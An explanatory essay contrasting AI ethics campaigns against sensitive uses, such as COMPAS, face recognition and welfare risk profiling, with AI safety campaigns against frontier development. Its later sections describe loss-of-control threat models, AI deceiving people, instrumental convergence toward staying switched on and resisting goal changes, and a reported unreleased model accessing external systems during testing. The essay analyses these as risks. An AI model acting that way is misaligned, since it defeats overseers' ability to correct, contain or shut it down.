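# AI ethics campaigns against sensitive uses and AI safety campaigns against dangerous development: how they differ, overlap and conflict

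## What do the two kinds of advocacy ask for?

Two communities of researchers and campaigners press governments and companies for limits on artificial intelligence (AI). The ethics community is concerned mainly with the injustice, discrimination and lack of accountability that AI systems cause in use. Its members have mostly asked police forces, welfare agencies, employers and armies to keep AI out of certain decisions, or to take responsibility for what it does there. The safety community is concerned mainly with what highly capable AI could do, above all escape human control. Its members have mostly asked the companies that build the most capable systems to slow down, to meet conditions before they continue, or to stop.

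The research behind the campaigns differs in a similar way. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared papers from the two fields. They found that ethics researchers write most of the papers on data collection without consent, software that manages workers, and people who have no recourse against an automated decision. They also found that safety researchers write most of the papers on collusion between AI agents, tampering with the signals that train an agent, and systems that improve themselves.

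### The stages of an AI system's life

Development means building a system, including training it and making it more capable. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well on large amounts of data. Release makes the trained model available for others to use, study, alter or build into products. Deployment puts a finished system into operation. Adoption is when a person, firm or public body decides to use the system for some purpose, and everyday use is what follows.

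Release and deployment don't always happen together. A company can publish a model's weights for anyone to run (an open-weights release) without operating a service itself. It can also deploy a model to its own staff months before outsiders see it, and much of the safety community's case depends on what happens during those months.

A related set of terms describes how a whole technology spreads, rather than the life of one system. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) for the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses "invention" for the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, and "innovation" for the development of products that people can use. Adoption is one person's, team's or firm's decision to use the technology. Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption grows, and it may require new laws and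 changes in how firms are organised. For example, a laboratory that finds a better training method has invented something, and a software firm that turns the resulting model into a tool for sorting benefit claims has innovated. An agency that buys the tool has adopted it, and diffusion has happened once most agencies work that way. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a normal technology in the sense that electricity is one, and they expect decades to pass between invention and diffusion.

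Three more terms recur in the demands. A general-purpose model is one that people can use for many tasks its developer did not fix in advance, and a frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, adds that there is then "no clear path to regaining control".

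A use of AI is sensitive if an error or abuse can deprive people of their liberty, livelihood, health, rights or life. Companies have adopted the phrase too. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* applies it to any scenario in which AI might directly deny someone financial, housing, employment, healthcare or other services, and to any that creates a significant risk of physical or psychological harm.

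### Typical demands

A use limit is a rule that bans or sets conditions on particular uses of an AI system. In *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders* (June 2026), the human rights organisation Amnesty International called on states to ban risk profiling in law enforcement, social security and migration. Risk profiling means trying to judge how likely particular people or groups are to break laws or rules. The ban would apply even where an official takes the final decision, and it would cover simple rule-based scoring as well as machine learning. Amnesty's reasons include discrimination and poor measurement. Fraud is hard to observe, so the builders of these systems use stand-ins such as claimants' honest mistakes, and an error on a form then counts as a sign of crime.

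A development limit is a rule that bans building a system or sets conditions on building it, usually because of its capability or the computing power used. California's bill SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required safety assessments for large models and a way to shut them down. The Center for AI Policy, a safety group, explained in its *Letter to the Editors of the Financial Times* that the bill was aimed at companies spending over $100 million on training. Other requests go directly to developers. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, made several in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), and these requests make up most of the safety rows below.

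| Community | Stage | Target | Remedy | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Adoption | Risk profiling in welfare, policing and migration | A ban, even if an official decides | Legislatures; public authorities |
| Ethics | Everyday use | Scoring systems already running | Openness, independent review, withdrawal of systems that breach rights | Agencies and those who oversee them |
| Ethics | Development | Generative AI built on personal data scraped from the web | Prohibition | States; AI companies |
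| Safety | Development | Models too capable for their developer's safeguards | Forecasts of capability, conditions on training, a slowdown or a halt | Frontier developers; governments |
| Safety | Development | Theft of a trained model | Security in place before anyone trains a more powerful one | Frontier developers |
| Safety | Deployment inside the company | Staff use of a model nobody has checked | Earlier tests for dangerous capabilities, monitoring, disclosure | Frontier developers |
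| Safety | Release | Help with weapons or cyberattacks | Tests and safeguards before release | Developers; governments |

The third row is not the only exception to the pattern. Until legislatures pass the ban on risk profiling, Amnesty International wants authorities to stop the development, production and sale of such systems as well as their use. This demand does restrict what can be built, but it covers systems built for one purpose, regardless of how capable they are.

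### One model, from training to a benefit claim

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model, tests it, releases it, and sells a welfare agency access to it. The agency uses the model to rank benefit claims, and staff investigate the highest-ranked claims first.

The case is invented, but it closely resembles a real one. In November 2026, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was testing a model to pick out claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), and the department said that staff would make every decision. The general-purpose model is the least typical part of the invented case. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 kinds of application that predict what individuals will do, and found mostly decades-old statistical methods, such as regression on a few hand-picked facts.

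The safety community is the first to object during training, for reasons unrelated to benefits. Once the weights exist, somebody can steal them, even if the company stops training. A capable agent might also misbehave during training. METR therefore wants the company to forecast the model's capabilities, secure the weights, and not build any model that its safeguards could not handle.

An ethics campaigner asks where the data for the same training run came from. Amnesty International's *Enormous Data Pipelines Powering Major Generative AI Systems* (2026) calls on states to prohibit standalone generative AI systems built through unlawful bulk scraping of the web. Standalone systems include chatbots and image generators, but not products in which generative AI is an added feature. The prohibition would therefore cover the company's own chatbot but might not cover the agency's claims software.

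The next stage is testing and internal use. METR wants the company to look for dangerous capabilities before its own staff use the model widely, because a test just before public launch is too late to stop an employee from misusing the model in secret. Ethics researchers have their own tests, mainly audits for bias, but at this stage they have little information about how the model will be used. Nobody at the company knows that a welfare agency will be a customer, so nobody has asked how the model treats claimants who write in broken English or whose income changes every week.

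When a company releases a model, the safety concern is what strangers could do with it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that when models are released with open weights, ethics researchers ask who is liable and accountable for them, while safety researchers ask how people might misuse them. Ethics researchers also want each model to come with documentation for buyers on what went into it and how it performs.

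The ethics community's main objection comes once the agency signs the contract, and its strength depends on what the ranking measures. If a high rank means "probably cheating", the agency is doing risk profiling in Amnesty's sense, which Amnesty wants banned whether or not a caseworker signs off each decision. The objection is milder if a high rank means "probably in urgent need". The DWP already uses a tool to flag that kind of need. DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, an official record of the tool, describes software that uses a language model to read about 25,000 scanned letters and documents a day and flag people who may need urgent help. The Independent reported concern that nobody tells claimants about the scanning.

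Most safety campaigners would not object to this particular purchase. Those who did would be thinking of what Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control, in which institutions come to rely on AI for so many decisions that humans gradually lose control without any dramatic event, though one agency's ranking tool would be a very small part of that.

Once a system is in everyday use, the people it harms can be identified, such as a welfare claimant with a high fraud score who waits months under investigation and cannot find out why. Campaigners at this stage ask for changes an agency could make within the year. In Denmark, Amnesty International asked the authorities to ban the use of data on "foreign affiliation", or any proxy for it, in fraud scoring. In Britain, it wanted an independent review of the Department for Work and Pensions' digital systems, an end to any that breach human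 rights, and a guarantee that AI would never be mandatory, according to JURIST's *UK use of AI in digital welfare system sparks human rights concerns*. Systems are sometimes taken out of use, though campaigning may not be the reason. Sweden suspended a welfare-profiling system in November 2025 after investigations found that it wrongly and disproportionately flagged marginalised groups, according to Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* (2026).

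The same agency can also face outside threats of the kind that concern the safety community. In *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack*, Constantin (2026) reported the British prime minister's statement that AI tools had enabled a hack of the DWP's benefits system. Rules about how the department ranks claims would not have prevented that attack.

### Can a technology be unsafe before anyone applies it?

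Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, thinks lawmakers should not regulate the early stages. Ng (2024), in *Blenders Versus Bombs*, defines a technology as a tool that people can use to solve many kinds of problems, and an application as a specific implementation that meets particular customers' needs. An electric motor is a technology, and a blender, dialysis machine or guided bomb that contains one is an application. Ng argues that nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by inspecting its motor, and that a law holding motor makers liable for bombs would leave the world without blenders. He credits Narayanan and Kapoor with the general point that safety is a property of applications and not of models.

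Ng developed the practical side of this argument in an August 2024 essay for *Time*: developers cannot control what customers do later, so nobody can meet a duty to prevent all misuse. Ng does support some limits on use, including action against fake product reviews and non-consensual pornographic deepfakes. But Ng prefers such rules because they leave AI development free, while an ethics campaigner who wants the same rules usually wants to protect the person depicted. Newsom made a similar distinction in a passage of the veto message quoted in Strange Loop Canon's *AI bill vetoed, what's next*: the bill "does not take into account" whether a system is deployed in a high-risk setting.

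Safety advocates reply that some capabilities are dangerous before anyone applies them. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) supported SB 1047 because of severe risks from the next generation of AI "if it is developed without sufficient care and oversight". METR compares AI to dangerous pathogens rather than to a motor. Laboratories that study such pathogens must take strong security measures long before anyone deploys anything, because merely having the pathogen puts the public at risk.

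Ng has conceded that the way a technology is built can make it unsafe. Ng's *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”* (2025) argues that a laptop is neither safe nor unsafe until somebody uses it, whereas a badly built airplane is unsafe even with a skilled pilot. Ng considers AI more like the laptop. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the slogans suggest, and is about whether a frontier model is more like a laptop or an airplane.

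Evidence from 2026 favours the airplane comparison, at least for the most capable models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed in July that limited internal use of a long-running model had revealed kinds of failure that existing tests missed, and that the company had paused access. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI tightened controls on its research systems in August, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity testing. Neither incident involved a customer misusing a model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capability. The company had paused part of its training for two weeks and was holding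 back its largest planned run.

A defender of Ng could say that an internal test is already an application, since engineers switched the model on and gave it a task. This would save Ng's principle, but rules on applications would then have to cover the developer's own research, which Ng wanted to leave free of rules. Theft is the weaker example for the safety side. Stolen weights do harm only when somebody uses them, so Ng is right about where the damage happens. METR argues that by then the developer has lost the chance to prevent it. These examples don't show that ordinary models are dangerous in themselves, and METR limits its claim to powerful ones, such as those that might automate AI research or help to build advanced biological weapons.

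### People who fit neither label, or both

"Ethics" and "safety" describe tendencies. Ng belongs to neither community, nor do most of the officials, lawyers and engineers who apply the rules. Others work in both. Kasirzadeh, who studies the divide, helped to write the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as did Kapoor. Its senior advisers included Narayanan and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who both signed the letter supporting SB 1047, were also senior advisers. The 2025 edition had covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, but despite this mix of contributors, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of capability.

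Even the meaning of "safety" is disputed. In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, says that preventing extinction and getting banks to make fair loans are separate projects and need separate names. Nelson replied that work on safe algorithms had always covered harms such as consumer fraud and the surveillance of workers, and that the narrow meaning was newer.

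## Why did the ethics community come to campaign against particular uses?

The ethics community's calls for bans grew out of audits of systems that courts and companies already used. From about 2016, journalists and academics obtained these systems' outputs and counted the errors by race and sex. The early audits led mostly to requests for better data and more openness. Campaigners called for outright bans on particular uses later, when they concluded that some of the problems could not be fixed.

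### COMPAS and two meanings of a fair score

COMPAS is a commercial program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. In May 2016, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores with what defendants went on to do.

Reporters obtained scores for all 18,610 people the county had scored in 2013 and 2014, kept those scored before trial, and searched court and jail records for new offences within two years. They treated any score of 5 or above as "higher risk". Among the 7,214 people whose records covered enough time, the pattern of errors was very different for black and white defendants.

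| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those who did not reoffend, share labelled higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share labelled low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Of those labelled higher risk, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

The developer, Northpointe, told ProPublica that it did not accept the analysis. Its fuller defence relied on the bottom row of the table. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, and a high score meant nearly the same likelihood for both groups. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder in a journal of the US courts, concluded that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had failed to show racial bias.

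Simple arithmetic explains how both sides could be looking at the same data. A group's false positive rate (the top row) is the product of three ratios:

(reoffenders ÷ non-reoffenders) × (wrong flags ÷ correct flags) × (correct flags ÷ reoffenders)

The terms cancel, leaving wrong flags divided by non-reoffenders, which is the false positive rate. In ProPublica's data there were 1.06 reoffenders for every non-reoffender among black defendants, and 0.65 among white defendants. If the other two ratios had been the same for both groups, at the average for the whole sample, COMPAS's false positive rates would still have been about 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants. If a score's flags are equally reliable in both groups and it catches the same share of reoffenders in each, it has to wrongly flag a larger share of non-reoffenders in the group with the higher recorded rate of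 reoffending.

That rate depends on police records. ProPublica counted new offences that led to a jail booking, so if officers book black residents more readily for the same conduct, the rate is biased before any software uses it. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) showed that ProPublica also mistakenly kept some reoffenders whom its two-year rule should have excluded, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting this barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's best-known finding still holds.

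The dispute mattered to later campaigns because a better model could not settle it. Somebody had to decide which kind of error was worse, and in Broward County a private company, Northpointe, had in effect decided. Defendants could not examine that decision because Northpointe kept its calculations secret, according to *Machine Bias*, the ProPublica news story published with the analysis. COMPAS was also not especially accurate. Given one defendant who reoffended and one who did not, it ranked the pair correctly about 64% of the time, below the 70% that Northpointe's own study had cited as the usual mark of satisfactory accuracy.

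### Gender Shades

The next influential audit tested software that classifies faces in photographs as male or female. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) suspected that the usual tests hid failures, because the photo collections used in those tests contained mostly light-skinned people (79.6% in one and 86.2% in another).

The researchers built a more balanced collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each face a type on a six-point skin colour scale, and they grouped the types into lighter and darker. In spring 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

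The products were 88% to 94% accurate overall. But the error rate for darker-skinned women was 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.5% for Face++ and 34.7% for IBM, while no product misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. To test whether poorer photographs from the African parliaments might explain the gap, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison on South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members' skin types varied widely, and found the same pattern.

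The study tested software that guesses gender, not the kind of face recognition that matters to police, which matches a face to a named person. The US standards institute NIST later tested 189 algorithms that do such matching. In one-to-one matching, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. This supported the suspicion that the problem was not limited to guessing gender.

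Buolamwini and Gebru asked for more representative test collections and separate accuracy figures for each group, not a ban. They left consent and redress for others to take up. But they were already concerned about police use, and warned that a confident but mistaken match could lead to a false accusation.

### Campaigns against face recognition

Civil rights groups turned the finding into a demand about policing. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes how the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service, in 2018. The ACLU compared members of Congress with a database of police mugshots, and the software wrongly matched 28 members, a disproportionate share of them people of colour. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80%, while police should require 95% or 99%. Raji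 and colleagues reply that Amazon had promoted the product with thresholds of 80% or 85%, and had advised raising them in manuals that customers did not read.

In May 2019, San Francisco barred its own agencies, including the police, from using face recognition. Somerville, Massachusetts, and Oakland, California, followed that summer. In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon paused police use of Rekognition for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police until Congress passed a law governing it. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society with nearly 100,000 members, also called for a suspension, ID Tech Wire reported.

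These limits have held unevenly. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021, but specialist suppliers such as Clearview AI had never stopped selling to police. New Orleans passed a ban in 2020 but let its police use face recognition again in 2022 to investigate violent crime. The federal bills of 2019 and 2020 to restrict face recognition all lapsed, and Route Fifty's *Feds are increasing use of facial recognition systems* (2021) described federal agencies expanding their use despite calls for a moratorium. The EU's AI Act sets the most far-reaching legal limit, banning police from using live face recognition in public places, with exceptions.

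Campaigners can win a pause from a company with little effort, but they then have little to enforce. Amazon, for example, could end its pause whenever it liked. A city ban is binding, but only on that city's officials, and a later council can repeal it.

### The case for limiting uses

Campaigners argue that AI systems are already doing documented harm to people who have little power to contest it, and that making a system more accurate does not make an unjust use of it just. They conclude that legislatures should ban some uses and, for others, make sure that people can challenge the result.

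The evidence of present harm is strong. Michigan's MIDAS system falsely accused more than 20,000 people of unemployment fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy and waited two years for the state to clear him. Police arrested Robert Williams because of a false face match. Reports of such cases rarely compare the software with the officials it assists or replaces. ProPublica, for example, checked COMPAS's predictions against what defendants later did, but not against what judges would have predicted unaided. A defender of automation can fairly ask for that comparison. Part of the answer is that software can repeat an error on a much larger scale, since a careless caseworker could not have accused 20,000 people.

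A case in Idaho shows how hard it can be to contest a formula's result. In 2011 the state began to build a formula to set how much assistance people with developmental and intellectual disabilities could receive. Some people's assistance was cut suddenly and drastically, and when the ACLU asked how the state had calculated the amounts, officials replied that the formula was a trade secret. A class action forced the state to disclose it, which revealed that the builders had thrown out two-thirds of their records because of errors and entries that made no sense. Staff who heard appeals had not questioned the formula's results because they thought they lacked the authority and expertise to do so. The case is a good argument for disclosure and a working appeals process, but a weaker one for a ban, because the flaws came out once outsiders could examine the formula.

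The case for bans depends mostly on the claim about accuracy, and the aftermath of Gender Shades tests that claim. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the portraits through the three products again in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit, and the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Microsoft's gap between its best and worst groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5. Amazon, which the first audit had not named, misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women. So public pressure worked, at least on the companies named in the first audit and on the task it measured.

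This success answered the complaint that the products worked badly for darker-skinned women, but not the complaint that police should not be able to identify everyone who walks past a camera. An accurate system makes that identification easier than a faulty one does. Even the repair harmed people it was meant to help, because IBM assembled a more diverse set of faces from Flickr photographs of people who had never agreed to help train face recognition.

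Campaigners who had relied on bias therefore had an argument that got weaker each time a vendor improved its product. The Association for Computing Machinery, for example, wanted its suspension to last until there were legal standards, including standards for accuracy. A vendor that improves its product can quote the auditors' own figures when it sells to the next police force. In 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that favours firm legal limits on the technology industry, similarly argued that audits in general treat bias as a flaw that engineers can remove, and that companies can absorb audits as a cost of doing business. It quoted Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald's complaint that the research field leaves no room to ask "even if a system executes its task perfectly, would it be just?"

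For some uses, greater accuracy is a remedy. If a hospital's software misreads scans of dark skin, fixing the error removes the injustice. Better matching would also make wrongful arrests such as Williams's rarer. But accuracy is no cure where the objection would remain even if every output were correct, as with the constant tracking of people who are suspected of nothing. Someone has to make that case separately for each use, and an audit of error rates can't establish it.

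Raji asked for more than better numbers. In a 2020 interview about the follow-up audit, summarised in Biometric Update's *Facial recognition needs auditing and ethics standards to be safe*, she suggested that police systems should come off the market if outsiders know nothing about how they actually operate, and stay off until that information exists.

### When the system does not work at all

Raji and colleagues later made a case against many deployed systems that does not depend on a theory of justice. Their case was that a product that does not work has no benefits to weigh against its drawbacks, so it should not be on sale. They argued that critics as well as salespeople had been assuming that AI products work. For example, someone who tries to balance a hiring tool's accuracy against its fairness has already accepted that the tool predicts who will be good at the job.

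To show how often the assumption fails, they went through a public database of more than 800 AI controversies and selected 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology had caused the reported harm. They sorted these into four groups.

| Kind of failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible task | No available data could support the prediction | Inferring criminality from a face; predicting crime from police records |
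| Engineering failure | Poor design, bad data or missing safeguards | Idaho's formula for disability assistance |
| Failure after deployment | Real conditions differ from those the designers planned for | Las Vegas police used unsuitable photos in almost half of a year's face searches |
| Communication failure | The seller overstates or misdescribes what the product can do | Amazon's promotion of Rekognition to police |

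The argument is useful to campaigners because the law already covers products that don't work. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims, and a buyer can sue for breach of warranty. An injured person may also be able to sue the maker, although no court had yet held a maker liable for defective software under product liability law. The argument also makes discrimination cases easier. A tool that disadvantages one group must at least predict what its user says it predicts, and many tools would fail that test before anyone had to settle what fairness requires.

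The study cannot show how common failure is, because Raji and colleagues chose the 283 cases for having gone wrong, and nobody knows how many systems ran without trouble over the same decade. Their opening sentence, "Deployed AI systems often do not work", is a reasonable reading of many bad examples, but they did not measure a failure rate.

How much of this still holds in 2026 depends on the system. Frontier models write working software and solve research-level mathematics problems, so it would be wrong to assume that they don't function. Raji and colleagues also called the fear of losing control of an AI system "extremely premature", because it depended on the industry being able to get its systems to carry out clearly stated goals. This reasoning was questionable even in 2022, since many safety researchers fear a very capable system that does not do what its developers intended. The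 judgement looks weaker still after OpenAI's trouble with its unreleased models in 2026.

The argument holds up much better for the narrow systems it was really about. Narayanan and Kapoor found that most tools that predict what individuals will do still use decades-old statistics, so progress in frontier models does not improve them. An agency could replace its old formula with a frontier model, which might fix the engineering failures. It would not fix the impossible tasks, because arrest records leave out crimes that nobody reported or that police ignored, and no model can recover those crimes from the records. It also would not give a claimant someone to appeal to.

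The rest of the argument also applies to general-purpose models, in a changed form. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reprinted the taxonomy in its chapter on malfunctions. The concern there is that buyers misjudge what a general-purpose product can do because tests are hard to design, some faults appear only in real use, and advertising may mislead. For example, a model that is excellent at programming can still be a poor choice for deciding who gets disability assistance.

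### An early argument against building larger models

Most of this work concerned what people should use AI for, but *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) questioned whether researchers should keep building ever larger language models, which are systems trained to predict text. The paper became famous before it was published, because of a dispute at Google, where Gebru co-led a team on AI ethics. Google asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions for agreeing, and in December 2020 the company announced that it had accepted her resignation. Gebru said that Google had fired her.

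Bender, Gebru and colleagues began their argument with the environmental effects of training large language models. The computing used to train the largest models had grown 300,000-fold in six years. One estimate put the emissions from an elaborate search for a better model design at 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. Bender and her colleagues asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, which is threatened by rising seas, to bear the environmental harm of English-language models when nobody was building comparable ones for Dhivehi, their language.

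The next objection is to the training data. A bigger collection of web text isn't necessarily more representative. OpenAI trained its GPT-2 model on pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Cleaning the data can narrow it further. One widely used collection left out any page containing any of about 400 listed words, mostly sexual terms, and so lost pages that gay and transgender people had written about their own lives. Because nobody can read everything in collections this large, Bender, Gebru and colleagues proposed that researchers collect only as much data as they can afford to document, and recommended standard forms of documentation for datasets and models.

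They also argued that fluent text misleads people. In their account, a language model stitches together sequences of words according to how they occurred in its training data, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance). Readers supply the meaning themselves and may trust words for which nobody is accountable. In one of their examples, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

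The parrot image suggests that such systems would succeed only at tasks where manipulating the form of language is enough. That prediction has failed. Developers now train models further after the initial training on text prediction, and the resulting models have solved mathematical problems that were not in their training data. Philosophers still debate whether the models understand anything. But the objections about energy, undocumented data and accountability never depended on the models being weak, and they apply more strongly to larger models.

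The paper concluded that the field should back off from ever larger models. This limit on development came from the ethics community, but it differs from the limits that safety campaigners propose. It was an appeal to researchers rather than a proposed law, and the ceiling it suggested depended on what people could document and afford, not on what a model could do. Some of the same researchers returned to these themes in 2023, when they replied to an open letter calling for a pause on training the most powerful models.

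### AI in military targeting

By 2026 the campaigns over use also covered frontier models. In June, Amnesty International and other organisations and individuals called for AI to be kept out of the "kill chain", the steps by which armed forces find, select and attack a target. Their *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) cites an NBC investigation that found Anthropic's Claude model and the Maven Smart System, a military data platform, helped support American and Israeli attacks on Iran. The two countries reportedly struck nearly 2,000 targets in the first 48 hours.

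The signatories want states to stop using AI tools in targeting, stop exporting them for that purpose, and disclose how they use AI in hostilities. They want companies throughout the supply chain, including those that train frontier models, to refuse contracts with armed forces that may be violating international law. They argue that companies should refuse before signing, because they may have little control afterwards. They cite reports that Google and Amazon suspended their usual terms of service in contracts with the Israeli government.

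The signatories object partly to unreliability, quoting Anthropic's admission that frontier systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. But their main objection would apply even to a system that worked as intended. If software produces targets faster than officers can examine them, officers approve them without properly checking them, and nobody is clearly responsible for the deaths. The signatories therefore reject both technical guardrails and a "human in the loop" as remedies. People on a target list are also less able to contest the result than anyone else in this history, because they don't learn of the decision until the strike.

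The demand is partly conditional. The signatories say that no technical or procedural fix works "currently", and they would allow exports for non-lethal military decisions once there is real accountability and meaningful human control. A government could reply that it is close to meeting those conditions, much as face recognition vendors replied to the audits with better figures. Supporters of military AI claim that it makes attacks more precise. The signatories answer that it has made them more destructive in practice, but their evidence covers the speed and scale of the strikes and does not separate the effect of the software from the effect of the decision to bomb so many places. They acknowledge that much about AI's role in the attacks on Iran remains unclear, and only the armed forces that used it have the records that would settle the question.

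## Why did the safety community come to campaign against development itself?

The ethics community began with errors it could count in systems already in use, while the safety community began with an argument about systems that nobody had built. For about twenty years, most of its members worked on how to make such systems safe, and few asked companies to build them more slowly. Organised campaigns to slow or stop development started only in 2023.

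### Twenty years of research first

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, at first to speed up the arrival of AI smarter than people. Within a few years he had decided that such an AI would probably be disastrous unless somebody first solved the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people want. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a wide audience.

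Both wrote about hypothetical machines, which gave ordinary AI engineers little to work on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, described faults that engineers could study in existing systems. Its running example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because its instructions didn't say that vases matter. If the robot earned points for seeing no mess, it might cover its camera. Safety gradually became a normal research speciality, with jobs at the companies building the most advanced systems.

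The computer scientist Bill Joy had called for giving up dangerous technologies, which he termed "relinquishment", back in 2000. Most safety researchers thought this was hopeless, because AI could bring so much money and military power that careless developers would take over if careful ones stopped. Many also wanted advanced AI eventually, since a safe version might cure diseases and help people deal with other dangers, and there seemed to be plenty of time before it arrived.

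### What changed in 2022 and 2023

The safety community first lost its sense of having time. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who signed the 2023 pause letter, recounts in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) that the most careful forecast of 2020 put the median date for transformative AI about three decades away. Ajeya Cotra made that forecast by comparing trends in computing with estimates of how much computing the human brain does. By 2024 many forecasts had shrunk to less than ten years, largely because people could now compare the newest models with humans directly. OpenAI released one of those models, GPT-4, in March 2023.

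Shorter forecasts matter because alignment research takes time. If alignment needs twenty years of work, a thirty-year forecast leaves enough time to solve it, but a five-year forecast does not. Häggström attributes the new interest in braking AI development to these shorter forecasts and the lack of any convincing plan for alignment.

In December 2022, Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasts, argued in the essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* that the safety community had dismissed slowing down as impossible without examining the option. Societies often hold back technologies that somebody would profit from, such as human cloning, and biologists had once paused their own research on recombinant DNA. Grace also disputed the comparison with an arms race. A country gains nothing by being first to build a machine that kills everyone, so a government that believed in the danger would have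 a selfish reason to hold back.

Past cases partly support Grace. Governments abandoned most of the 30 to 40 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons. But several of the abandoned military projects had uncertain benefits and produced nothing to sell before they were finished. AI companies earn money from every intermediate model, which makes restraint much harder.

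### The argument for limits on development

The case that the campaigns now rely on has five steps:

1. AI may come to exceed people in the abilities that decide who is in control.
2. The goals of such an AI may not be ours.
3. No method yet assures that they are.
4. The danger can arise before public release.
5. Limits must therefore bind during development.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky supplied most of the reasoning for the first three steps. The best evidence for the fourth step comes from accidents at AI companies in 2026.

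### Could AI exceed people in the abilities that matter?

Häggström starts from evolution, which produced human intelligence by a slow and crude search. That search is unlikely to have found the best possible mind, and engineers can imitate evolution while also using the brain as a template. The resulting AI would not need a body, because it could persuade or deceive people into acting for it. Häggström gives special weight to skill at AI research, because once AI systems match human researchers, each generation could help build the next, and progress might become many times faster.

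Critics in 2023 pointed to GPT-4's errors in reasoning, but improvements in later models have largely removed that objection. A better one follows from Narayanan and Kapoor's view that technologies take decades to spread. A system that can prove theorems still has no authority over a bank or an army until somebody grants it, and on this view slow adoption will give people many chances to refuse.

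The reply is that slow diffusion protects the public more than it protects the developer, because a laboratory can adopt its own model as soon as it works. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI gives models in internal use access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. This answers the claim that AI can gain power only slowly, but it doesn't show that an AI with such access could take control of a society, which remains the most speculative part of the case. The think tank IFP found empirical support for rapid progress towards automated AI research, but judged that people understand much less well how far this would speed up AI or what risks it would bring.

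### Would its goals differ from ours?

Two ideas support the second step. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a highly intelligent AI could have making paperclips as its only goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips and an AI whose goal is to prove theorems would both do better if they stayed switched on, acquired resources and kept anyone from changing their goals.

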